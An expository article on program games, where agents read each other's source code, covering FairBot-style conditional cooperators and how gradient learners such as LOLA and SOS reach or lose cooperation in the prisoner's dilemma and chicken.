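# Learning agents and language models in games where players read each other's programs

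## Games played by programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1980s, and some prefer the name "open-source game". Their best-known result is that programs able to read each other can cooperate where self-interested players choosing for themselves would not.

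In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software agents that bid and trade on the Internet. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) also considered human institutions, because one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code. Language models are newer candidates for such players, since they can write programs as well as read them. Nearly all of the theory, though, concerns programs that a theorist wrote by hand. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether a learning system would arrive at such a program and keep it.

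### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player 1's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
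| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Player 1 therefore gets more by defecting whatever Player 2 does, and the same is true for Player 2. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own.

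The argument depends on Player 2's action staying the same when Player 1's action changes. This may not be true in a program game, because Player 2's program can respond to the program Player 1 submits.

### From actions to programs

The underlying game whose actions the programs choose is the base game, here the prisoner's dilemma. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two submitted programs and u₁ for Player 1's payoff in the base game. Program p₁ runs with p₂ as its input and returns an action, p₁(p₂); program p₂ likewise returns p₂(p₁). Player 1's payoff in the program game is then

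U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁( p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁) ),

and Player 2's has the same form. The pair (p₁, p₂) is a program equilibrium if no other program p₁′ gives U₁(p₁′, p₂) > U₁(p₁, p₂), and no replacement for p₂ improves Player 2's payoff either. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

The definition needs a rule for programs that run forever. Tennenholtz's programming language has no loops, so every program in it stops. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows richer programs and suggests treating a program that doesn't halt as if it had chosen a default action, such as defection.

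The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots are in program equilibrium because any program playing against DefectBot earns 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They show that any equilibrium of the base game that involves no randomizing is also an equilibrium of the program game, where each player submits a program that always plays the same action. Letting programs read each other's code can add cooperative equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

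### CliqueBot

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described it in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz later took it up. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Player 1 submits any other program instead, the texts no longer match and Player 2's CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 3. The same is true for Player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it yields mutual cooperation in a game the players play only once.

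CliqueBot defects even against a copy of itself that has one extra space. Two programmers who both submit CliqueBot, but with that difference, therefore get 1 each, the same as if both had simply submitted programs that always defect. Caspar Oesterheld gave a similar example to Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. One programmer's program tests whether the two programs are equal and cooperates if they are, while the other's tests whether they differ and defects if they do. Both programs defect because their texts differ, even though their logic is the same.

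CliqueBot makes it harder to search for a good program, by hand or by machine, because the payoff against it rises from 1 to 3 only when a program matches its text exactly. A program that differs by one character earns no more than DefectBot does, so the searcher can't tell from the payoff that the program is almost right.

Tennenholtz also used text comparison to prove a much broader result, of a type that game theorists call a folk theorem. Some program equilibrium yields any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if they like, provided that each player gets at least as much as they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs in the table,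 the full cooperator averages 1.8 and the other player 3.8. The full cooperator accepts this because any other program would trigger defection and yield at most 1. There are therefore many cooperative equilibria, some quite lopsided, and two players who aim for different ones can end up punishing each other.

### FairBot and grounded FairBot

FairBot tests what the opponent's program does and ignores how its text is laid out. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Barasz and colleagues prove this using a result in logic called Löb's theorem, and credit the proof to Vladimir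 Slepnev. The two FairBots can even be written in different programming languages. Strictly speaking, the original FairBot is not a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version that checks only proofs up to some fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. FairBot's weaknesses include cooperating with CooperateBot, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn 5. It also relies on proofs about its opponent's output, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

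Grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, introduced, uses simulation in place of proof. The obvious design would run the opponent's program and copy its action, but two such programs would run each other forever. Grounded FairBot therefore cooperates without looking with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against grounded FairBot and copies the result. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations goes on until one of them takes the ε branch, after roughly 1/ε steps on average. That last simulation returns "cooperate", every program above it copies the answer, and both players cooperate. The blind cooperation does cost something. DefectBot earns 5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε against grounded FairBot, or 1.2 when ε is 0.05, which is still far below 3. An opponent that defects only part of the time is the more serious threat, and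 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it makes full cooperation the best response only while ε is at most 1/3. (Oesterheld's limit of 2/3 belongs to a milder game in which defecting against a cooperator pays 4.)

Programs like these are conditional cooperators, which means they cooperate only if the opponent's program meets some test, usually that it cooperates in return. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that FairBot and grounded FairBot also cooperate with each other, while CliqueBot and either of them defect against each other. Two players can therefore cooperate even if one chooses FairBot and the other chooses grounded FairBot.

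### Finding such a program and keeping it

All of these results concern fixed programs. To check whether two programs form an equilibrium, one changes one of them and compares the payoffs. This does not show how a player could get from an arbitrary program to a cooperative one. Two DefectBots also form an equilibrium, so equilibrium alone is no reason to expect cooperation over defection.

Even a player who starts at a cooperative equilibrium may not stay there. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching programs alone, but some may be able to switch without lowering their payoff. Against FairBot, for example, a player earns 3 with either FairBot or CooperateBot. If that player drifts to CooperateBot, the opponent can switch to DefectBot and earn 5.

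Simulations in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) support this worry. The learners could adopt close variants of grounded FairBot, but those that simply adjusted their policies in whatever direction raised their own payoff still ended up defecting against each other.

Critch and colleagues object more fundamentally to relying on equilibrium. They argue that the designers of two programs often cannot foresee what the programs will do when they meet, even with both source codes, and that it then makes little sense to model the designers as being in equilibrium. They propose that researchers study the outcomes of particular pairings in their own right. It seems right to us to do this before looking for equilibria, at least for learning systems, since nobody chose their programs for being easy to analyse.

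### Cooperation without reading any code

Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without access to each other's code. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and see each other's past moves. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

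Players have less reason to cooperate when they know which round is last. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. If both players expect a defection in the tenth round regardless of what happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end avoids this problem. Cooperating throughout is then a best response to tit-for-tat as long as each round has at least a two-in-three chance of leading to another.

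Grounded FairBot in effect plays tit-for-tat inside a single game, as Oesterheld pointed out when he introduced the program. Its blind cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's first round, and the action it simulates corresponds to the opponent's last move. The limits on the two strategies also match, because a chain of simulations that stops with probability at most 1/3 at each step continues with probability at least 2/3.

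The choice of base game matters when testing whether code reading produces cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for a ten-round iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives its opponent's code but can ignore it and play tit-for-tat, so mutual cooperation is only weak evidence that reading mattered. Hutter's base game lasts a single round, so the policies have no past moves to react to.

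### Who reads what, and when

Researchers use "transparency" for several arrangements that work differently. In a program game proper, each submitted program reads the opponent's program at run time. A player who submits a different program can therefore change the opponent's action in the same game, which is why cooperation can hold in a single encounter.

Sometimes the author, rather than the program, reads the opponent's earlier code before writing a new program. This alone does not protect a cooperator in the current game. An author who expects the opponent to submit CooperateBot again does best by submitting DefectBot, and the opponent cannot retaliate until the next submission. If such authors cooperate, it is because they will meet again, as in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

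A learner may also read the opponent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to predict the opponent's next update. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) built LOLA, a learner that accounts for how its own parameters affect what the opponent will learn next. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners arrived at tit-for-tat, while learners that treated each other as fixed mostly came to defect. LOLA used the opponent's parameters only during training, and the resulting policies responded only to past moves. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates those parameters from the opponent's behaviour.

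Studies often combine these arrangements. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's matches, the programs receive each other's code at run time, and the language models that write them also see the opponent's program from the previous meta-round (one cycle of submitting and playing). If the players cooperate, that result alone does not show which kind of reading was responsible. Hutter's learners could both predict the opponent's action during play and foresee its next update. When Hutter ran them without the foresight, they could still predict each other's actions, but they learned to defect.

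## Why simple learning rules move away from conditional cooperation

Hutter's learners had cooperative policies available, but their learning rule led them to defect when they did not anticipate each other's learning. A player that only adjusts its policy to raise its current payoff has no reason to become a conditional cooperator when its opponent ignores what it does. It also has little reason to remain one, because cooperating unconditionally gives at least as high a payoff against an opponent that already cooperates. Two small models make both problems precise.

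### Drift among three programs

Suppose that the members of a large population meet at random in pairs, and that each submits CooperateBot, DefectBot or FairBot. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 |

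Let x, y and z be the shares of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, so that x + y + z = 1. Their average payoffs are

CooperateBot: 3x + 3z = 3 − 3y
DefectBot: 5x + y + z = 1 + 4x
FairBot: 3x + y + 3z = 3 − 2y

Defectors cannot invade a population of FairBots. If only these two programs are present, DefectBot earns 1 and FairBot earns 3 − 2y, where y is the share of DefectBots. FairBot therefore earns more than DefectBot as long as there are any FairBots.

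CooperateBots are harder to keep out. FairBot outscores CooperateBot by (3 − 2y) − (3 − 3y) = y, the share of defectors, so the two programs tie once the defectors are gone. Their proportions can then change by chance. The tie assumes that reading the opponent's program doesn't reduce FairBot's payoff. If its proof search reduces that payoff at all, CooperateBot earns more and replaces FairBot by selection as well as by chance.

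DefectBot's lead over FairBot is (1 + 4x) − (3 − 2y) = 4x + 2y − 2. Since the shares sum to 1, this equals 2(x − z). DefectBots therefore earn more than FairBots exactly when CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. While DefectBots are rare, this requires CooperateBots to make up more than half of the population. At 60% CooperateBots and 40% FairBots, for example, a rare DefectBot earns 3.4 and everyone else earns about 3.

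If some FairBots remain, they recover under replicator dynamics, a population model in which types that earn more than the average grow and the others shrink. FairBots gain on CooperateBots as long as there are defectors, so they eventually outnumber the CooperateBots and the defectors decline again. Duclaux and colleagues likewise find that replicator dynamics can select cooperative program equilibria. But the defectors' decline restores the tie between FairBots and CooperateBots, and the drift can start over. If the drift eliminates the FairBots, DefectBot takes over, since it earns more than CooperateBot against either remaining opponent.

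Two individual learners can move away from conditional cooperation in the same way if each keeps switching to a best response, the program that earns the most against the opponent's current program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) reports that best-response learning did not converge to the cooperative equilibria in its own experiments or in Hutter's earlier ones.

### A program that exploits unconditional cooperators

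One remedy is to lower the payoff of unconditional cooperation. Barasz and colleagues described PrudentBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

Adding a share w of PrudentBots to the population, so that x + y + z + w = 1, increases FairBot's lead over CooperateBot from y to y + 3w, because CooperateBot gets 0 against PrudentBot and FairBot gets 3. With any PrudentBots present, FairBot and CooperateBot no longer tie when there are no defectors. PrudentBot also leads DefectBot by 2(z + w), so defectors never do better than PrudentBots, however many CooperateBots both can exploit.

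The tie is now between PrudentBot and FairBot, which is less dangerous. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot is 2x, which is zero when there are no CooperateBots, so FairBots can slowly replace PrudentBots by drift. CooperateBots could then replace FairBots in the same way, as before. But while some PrudentBots remain, any CooperateBot that appears gives PrudentBots an advantage, so the population must lose all its PrudentBots before it returns to where it started.

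### Learners that predict each other

A player choosing among three programs can only jump from one to another. Hutter's learners instead adjust their policies gradually. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy consists of four probabilities:

- p, the probability that the learner acts on a prediction of its opponent;
- v, the probability that it cooperates when it acts without a prediction;
- r, the probability that it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
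- f, the probability that it cooperates after predicting defection.

The predicted opponent may itself be acting on a prediction, and so on. Hutter adds up the whole chain as an infinite series, which converges because p is at most 0.999. There is a shorter way to write it. The predicted opponent follows the same policy as the real one, so it cooperates with the same probability. If c_A and c_B are the probabilities that learners A and B cooperate, then, with A's own p, v, r and f,

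c_A = (1 − p)v + p[r c_B + f(1 − c_B)].

Collecting the terms gives a straight line:

c_A = a_A + b_A c_B, where a_A = (1 − p)v + pf and b_A = p(r − f).

The slope b_A is A's responsiveness, or how much A's probability of cooperating rises with B's. It is 0 for a player that always cooperates or always defects. For grounded FairBot, which has p = 1 − ε, v = r = 1 and f = 0, b_A is 1 − ε. B has an equation of the same form, and solving the two together gives c_A = (a_A + b_A a_B)/(1 − b_A b_B).

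Hutter sets the payoffs at 30 each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection, and 40 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator. A's expected payoff is therefore

V_A = 30 c_A c_B + 40(1 − c_A)c_B + 10(1 − c_A)(1 − c_B) = 10 − 10 c_A + 30 c_B.

The products of c_A and c_B cancel, which makes these payoffs easy to work with. Cooperating costs A 10 and gives B 30. But B also responds to A, so we can replace c_B with a_B + b_B c_A:

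V_A = 10 + 30 a_B + (30 b_B − 10) c_A.

Cooperating more therefore pays A only if B's responsiveness is above 1/3. A's own responsiveness doesn't enter into it.

A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats the opponent's parameters as fixed. Foerster and colleagues write its update as θ_A ← θ_A + δ∇_A V_A, where θ_A stands for A's parameters, δ is the learning rate and ∇_A is the gradient with respect to θ_A. Here A's parameters affect V_A only through c_A, so

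∇_A V_A = (30 b_B − 10) ∇_A c_A.

A naive learner can thus only try to cooperate more or cooperate less. Any change in its responsiveness is a side effect.

### The threshold in other games

The threshold is not peculiar to this model. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied learners who each choose a single number θ. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and player 2's rule is the same with the numbers swapped. The fixed coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's parameter. With R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for being the cooperator, they prove that naive learners who start near even odds move toward cooperation if γ exceeds

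γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S)

and toward defection if it is lower. (The theorem assumes that the denominator is positive.) Hutter's payoffs give 20/60, or 1/3 again. Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give 3/7, and in simulations with 20 random starts per value of γ, the switch to cooperation came close to the predicted point.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold also depends on how much the players already cooperate, rising from 1/4 when both nearly always defect to 2/3 when both nearly always cooperate. Grounded FairBot's responsiveness is also 2/3 at its limit of ε = 1/3 in the same game.

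The theorem describes only the direction of learning near the midpoint. Todorov and colleagues show that at γ = 0.7, well above 3/7, full cooperation is not an equilibrium within the range of parameters they allow, because one player could gain about 1 by changing its parameter alone. Their basic model also fixes γ, so players cannot become less responsive. When players learned the coupling too, training that began with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs, but training that began with no dependence on either player's parameter did not reliably do so.

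### Naive learners from a random start

To see what Hutter's naive learners do, we need to know how each probability affects c_A. Leaving out the factor 1/(1 − b_A b_B), which is positive and common to all four, the derivatives are

for v: 1 − p
for r: p c_B
for f: p(1 − c_B)
for p: [r c_B + f(1 − c_B)] − v

Hutter draws the parameters at random so that all four probabilities start close to one half. Responsiveness is p(r − f), so it starts within a few hundredths of zero. The factor 30b − 10 is then about −10 for both learners, so both reduce v, r and f.

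Responsiveness, p(r − f), rises a little during learning but cannot reach 1/3. It rises because the opponent cooperates less, so predictions of defection become more common than predictions of cooperation, and f falls faster than r. But r also falls from one half, and so does p, because v drops fastest and acting without a prediction becomes the surer way to defect. Apart from the small random differences at the start, p(r − f) therefore cannot exceed ½ × ½ = ¼. Defecting pays throughout, and both learners approach full defection.

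### Naive learners that start near grounded FairBot

Hutter also started learners close to grounded FairBot, with p, v and r at about 0.95 and f at about 0.05. Responsiveness is then 0.86, well above the threshold. Two such learners cooperate only about 66% of the time at first, because each copies the slips it predicts in the other. The factor 30b − 10 is about 16, so learning pushes both toward more cooperation.

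The problem is that some changes that raise c_A also lower responsiveness. Increasing f and reducing p both do this. Reducing p raises c_A because a learner cooperates 95% of the time without a prediction but only 64% of the time with one. Increasing r raises both c_A and responsiveness, but r is already at 0.95 and has little room to grow. For two identical learners with a learning rate of 1, the first step raises cooperation from 66% to 94% and lowers responsiveness from 0.86 to 0.79.

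If both players were exactly grounded FairBot, c_B would be 1 and the derivatives for f and p would both be zero, which is the tie between FairBot and CooperateBot again. Small errors break the tie in favor of CooperateBot. Against the slightly noisy opponent that Hutter used, a learner that switches to unconditional cooperation raises its payoff from about 23 to about 29. Its responsiveness is then zero, so the opponent can earn 40 by defecting.

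Both learners keep moving toward unconditional cooperation until their responsiveness nears 1/3. Two identical learners would stop there, since the factor 30b − 10 would be zero for both. Real learners differ slightly, so one of them, say A, falls below 1/3 first. B now gains by defecting, while A still cooperates nearly all the time. Because c_B is at least b_B c_A and c_A is close to 1, B's responsiveness can't be much higher than its own rate of cooperation. So once B cooperates less than a third of the time, its responsiveness is below or very near 1/3, and soon A gains by defecting too. In Hutter's simulations, cooperation between naive learners began to break down after a few hundred steps.

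### Rewarding responsiveness

LOLA's method, known as opponent shaping, is to suppose that the opponent is about to take one naive step of size η and to maximize the payoff after that step, V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η∇_B V_B). For small η, the gradient has three terms:

1. ∇_A V_A, the naive gradient.
2. η(∇_B V_B) · ∇_B∇_A V_A, which anticipates the opponent's step.
3. η(∇_B V_A) · ∇_A∇_B V_B, which shapes the opponent's step.

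Foerster and colleagues used the naive and shaping terms and dropped the anticipation term. Hutter kept all three terms and computed the gradient without the small-η approximation.

In the linear model, B's naive step is η(30 b_A − 10)∇_B c_B. B therefore learns to cooperate more if A's responsiveness exceeds 1/3, and less if it does not. To first order, this step changes A's payoff by

η(30 − 10 b_A)(30 b_A − 10)|∇_B c_B|².

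As b_A goes from 0 to 1, the product of the two brackets rises continuously from −300 to 400, crossing zero at 1/3. A can now gain from being responsive.

The anticipation term does not capture this gain. Together with the naive term, it approximates the naive gradient at the parameters B is expected to have after its step, and that gradient still only tells A to cooperate more or less. The shaping term is different because it asks how B's step would change if A's parameters changed. It contains

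30η(30 − 10 b_A)|∇_B c_B|² ∇_A b_A,

which always pushes A toward higher responsiveness. (The rest of the term comes from A's effect on how sensitive c_B is to B's parameters, and it vanishes at an even start.) When all four probabilities are one half, the naive term pushes the parameter behind r down by 0.6, while the shaping term pushes it up by 2.6η. With η = 1 shaping wins, and A begins to reward predicted cooperation.

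Shaping does not push A to cooperate when it acts without a prediction, because v does not appear in b_A. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the same pattern in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Its agents quickly learned to shape naive learners but took longer to learn full cooperation, because the shaping objective gave them no reason to cooperate in the first round. Playing other shaping agents, which reward cooperation, gave them that reason. Similarly, in the linear model, the naive term starts to raise v once the opponent's responsiveness passes 1/3.

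Shaping also doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. Suppose A never cooperates when it predicts defection and cooperates half the time when it predicts cooperation, so that a_A = 0 and b_A = 0.5. If B is a naive learner, it gets 10 by always defecting and 15 by always cooperating, so it learns to cooperate, and A gets 35. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* learned extortionate policies of this kind when they trained against naive learners.

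### Keeping shaping stable

LOLA can also hurt both players. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a game in which two riders pedal a tandem while facing opposite directions. The riders choose x and y, and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y respectively. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1, for a joint payoff of 0. Each LOLA learner pushes harder because it expects the other to yield. With η = 0.1, they settle at x + y ≈ 1.31, for a joint payoff of about −0.82.

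Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), an alternative to LOLA, multiplies the shaping term by a number s between 0 and 1, recalculated at every step. One limit on s keeps the update from pointing against LookAhead, the update that uses only the naive and anticipation terms. The other makes s shrink with the square of the naive gradient once that gradient is small, so shaping fades out near a point where naive learners would stop. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, while LookAhead mostly defected. This fits the argument that only the shaping term rewards responsiveness.

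Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. A fixed point is a set of parameters at which every player's naive gradient is zero, and it is stable if a condition on the matrix of second derivatives holds there. They assume that the payoffs are smooth and that this matrix is invertible. They do not prove that the fixed point is cooperative.

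The theorem also gives no guarantee for the prisoner's dilemma model above. In that model, both naive gradients vanish at finite parameters only if both players' responsiveness is exactly 1/3. The parameter combinations that satisfy this form a continuous set, so the matrix cannot be invertible at any of them. Full defection is not a fixed point, because the learners approach it only as their parameters grow without limit. Evidence that SOS cooperates in this game therefore has to come from simulations.

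### Convergence theorems for other learners

Several theorems cover learners that do more than follow a gradient, but the players in these theorems choose actions in the base game each round and don't read each other's programs.

A no-regret learner's long-run average payoff is at least as high as it would have been if the learner had repeated any single action against the same opponent moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner must end up defecting in almost every round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each cooperative move earns at least 1 less than defecting would have, so a learner that cooperates in a tenth of the rounds averages at least 0.1 less per round than it would have by always defecting. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) notes that fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the frequencies of the opponent's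 past moves, must also end in defection.

This argument fails if the learners choose programs instead of actions, because switching from FairBot to DefectBot against a FairBot lowers the payoff from 3 to 1. Even so, the no-regret condition does not favour cooperation, because two players have no regret whether they both always submit FairBot or both always submit DefectBot.

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a different standard, the boundedly rational inductive agent. In each round, such an agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

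- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Their folk theorem covers any outcome, including one with correlated actions, that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. For any such outcome, some pair of these agents converges to play arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, any two such agents get at least the guaranteed amount in the long run, provided they consider some very simple hypotheses. In the prisoner's dilemma the guaranteed amount is 1, which is less than each player gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is possible even though the agents care only about the current round.

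For cooperation to last under this definition, the hypothesis that defecting earns 4 must fail its tests, so the opponent must defect often enough in the rounds when the agent tries defecting. The definition doesn't ensure that the two agents' tests coincide this way. The theorem only proves that some pair exists whose tests do. It equally allows pairs that cooperate 1% of the time and defect together otherwise, since each agent then gets 1.02. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but not that learners will reach it.

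If an agent has explicit beliefs, it also matters whether it treats its own action as evidence about its opponent. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of that repeated game if they see all past actions and best-respond to beliefs that treat the others' choices as independent of their own. The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's initial beliefs must give some weight to what the others will actually do. If the players care only about the current round, they defect.

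Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace these players with agents that predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Such an agent can reason that if it cooperates, a similar agent probably will too. The agents again play a repeated game with visible actions, and each knows its own payoffs. The theorem assumes that their beliefs contain a grain of truth, now about the agent's own behaviour as well, and never rule out any action. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, after some finite time and with probability above 1 − ε, the agents play what the paper calls an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, which are within ε of the true distribution of play.

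Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. Whether they end up cooperating or defecting depends on α, the probability each initially assigns to the other being a copy. If the other is not a copy, each assumes that its policy was drawn independently from the same set. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn from this set defects forever against a defector. If α is greater than m/(1 + m), the agents may defect for a while, but every round in which they act alike makes each more confident that the other is a copy, and eventually they cooperate forever. If α is at or below m/(1 + m), they always defect. With m = 0.1, the threshold for α is about 9%.

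## Simulations of gradient learners that can predict each other

The theorems leave open what happens when two learners can predict each other's actions and account for each other's learning. Hutter simulated this case in 2020 and revised the study in 2021. The study is an early, tightly controlled test of whether gradient learning can find a program like grounded FairBot.

### The set-up

Two learners play a single round of a game, each takes one gradient step, and they play again with their new parameters. As before, a learner acts on a prediction with probability p, and it cooperates with probability v without a prediction, r after predicting cooperation and f after predicting defection. Since p is at most 0.999, a learner acts without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. A learner can change only these four probabilities. They are enough to reproduce CooperateBot, DefectBot and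 grounded FairBot, but not PrudentBot, which would also have to predict how the opponent treats DefectBot.

Each run lasts 1,000 gradient steps, and Hutter ran every setting 100 times from different random starts. The software calculates the exact probability of each outcome from both players' parameters and differentiates the expected payoff, so the learners do not have to estimate anything from experience.

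Hutter mainly varied η, the step size that a learner assumes its opponent will take. The real learning rate, δ, is always 1. A learner with η near zero is effectively naive, while one with η far above 1 acts as if its opponent were about to take several steps at once. Hutter tried seven values of η from 0.1 to 100, with both LOLA and SOS. In the original SOS, all players share the factor that scales the shaping term. Opponents could hardly coordinate on a shared factor, so each of Hutter's learners calculates its own.

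### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Naive learners ended up always defecting, for the reasons given in the previous section, and so did LOLA learners with η well below 1. Mutual cooperation became more common as η rose and was almost certain when η was about 3 (three times the real learning rate). At still higher values, other outcomes became more frequent again, though mutual cooperation remained the most likely. Results were similar for pairs of LOLA learners, pairs of SOS learners and mixed pairs.

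With η = 1, the higher-scoring LOLA learner in each pair averaged 29.19 in the final game and the other averaged 28.74, compared with 30 for full cooperation. The standard deviations across runs were 2.14 and 3.19. Payoffs kept fluctuating after the first 200 steps, so the learners had not settled into a fixed pair of policies and were still trying to take advantage of each other.

The two learners ended up as unequal variants of grounded FairBot. Both almost always cooperated after predicting cooperation. The learner with the higher payoff often defected when it acted without a prediction. The other often acted without a prediction, and often cooperated even after predicting defection. Hutter's explanation is that two learners close to grounded FairBot both gain by moving toward unconditional cooperation, as naive learners do. Once one has moved, the other can gain by defecting occasionally.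 The shaping term stops the more cooperative learner from moving so far that its opponent would gain by always defecting. Small initial differences determine which learner takes which role.

When Hutter started LOLA learners close to grounded FairBot, they kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps, unlike the naive learners described earlier. They kept p close to 1 but became more forgiving than grounded FairBot, and this forgiveness keeps one slip from setting off a series of retaliations. They had room to become more forgiving because, with p and r near 1, responsiveness stays above the threshold of 1/3 as long as f is below about 2/3.

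This study's main result for the prisoner's dilemma is that learners using LOLA or SOS with a suitable η usually reached mutual cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the study as showing that transparent reinforcement learning agents do not converge to cooperative equilibria, but that is true only of the naive learners.

Without prediction, two LOLA learners would also defect in this one-round game, even though they anticipate each other's learning. If p were fixed at 0, B's probability of cooperating would depend only on B's own v, and B's gradient would be −10∇_B c_B whatever A's parameters were, so A could not influence B's learning.

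Players can also learn to cooperate by remembering the previous round instead of predicting each other. In an appendix, Hutter replaced the one-round game with an infinitely repeated one in which each player reacts to the previous round and future payoffs shrink by 1% per round. Mutual cooperation was again the most likely outcome for η between about 1 and 10. The two settings are not quite equivalent, since a player in the repeated game can also react to its own last move. That allows strategies such as "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

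### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets the best payoff, but if neither swerves they crash. Hutter used these payoffs:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

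The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the bottom right cell, where the payoff for mutual defection falls from 10 to −30. Defecting, which here means going straight, is then no longer always best. If the opponent swerves with probability c, a player earns 30c by swerving and 40c − 30(1 − c) = 70c − 30 by going straight, so going straight is better only if c is above 3/4. The game has two equilibria without randomizing, and in each of them one player swerves while the other goes straight. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

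Naive learners reach one of these equilibria. One learns always to go straight and the other always to swerve, and small differences at the start determine which does which. They average 20 each across runs, compared with 30 if both swerved.

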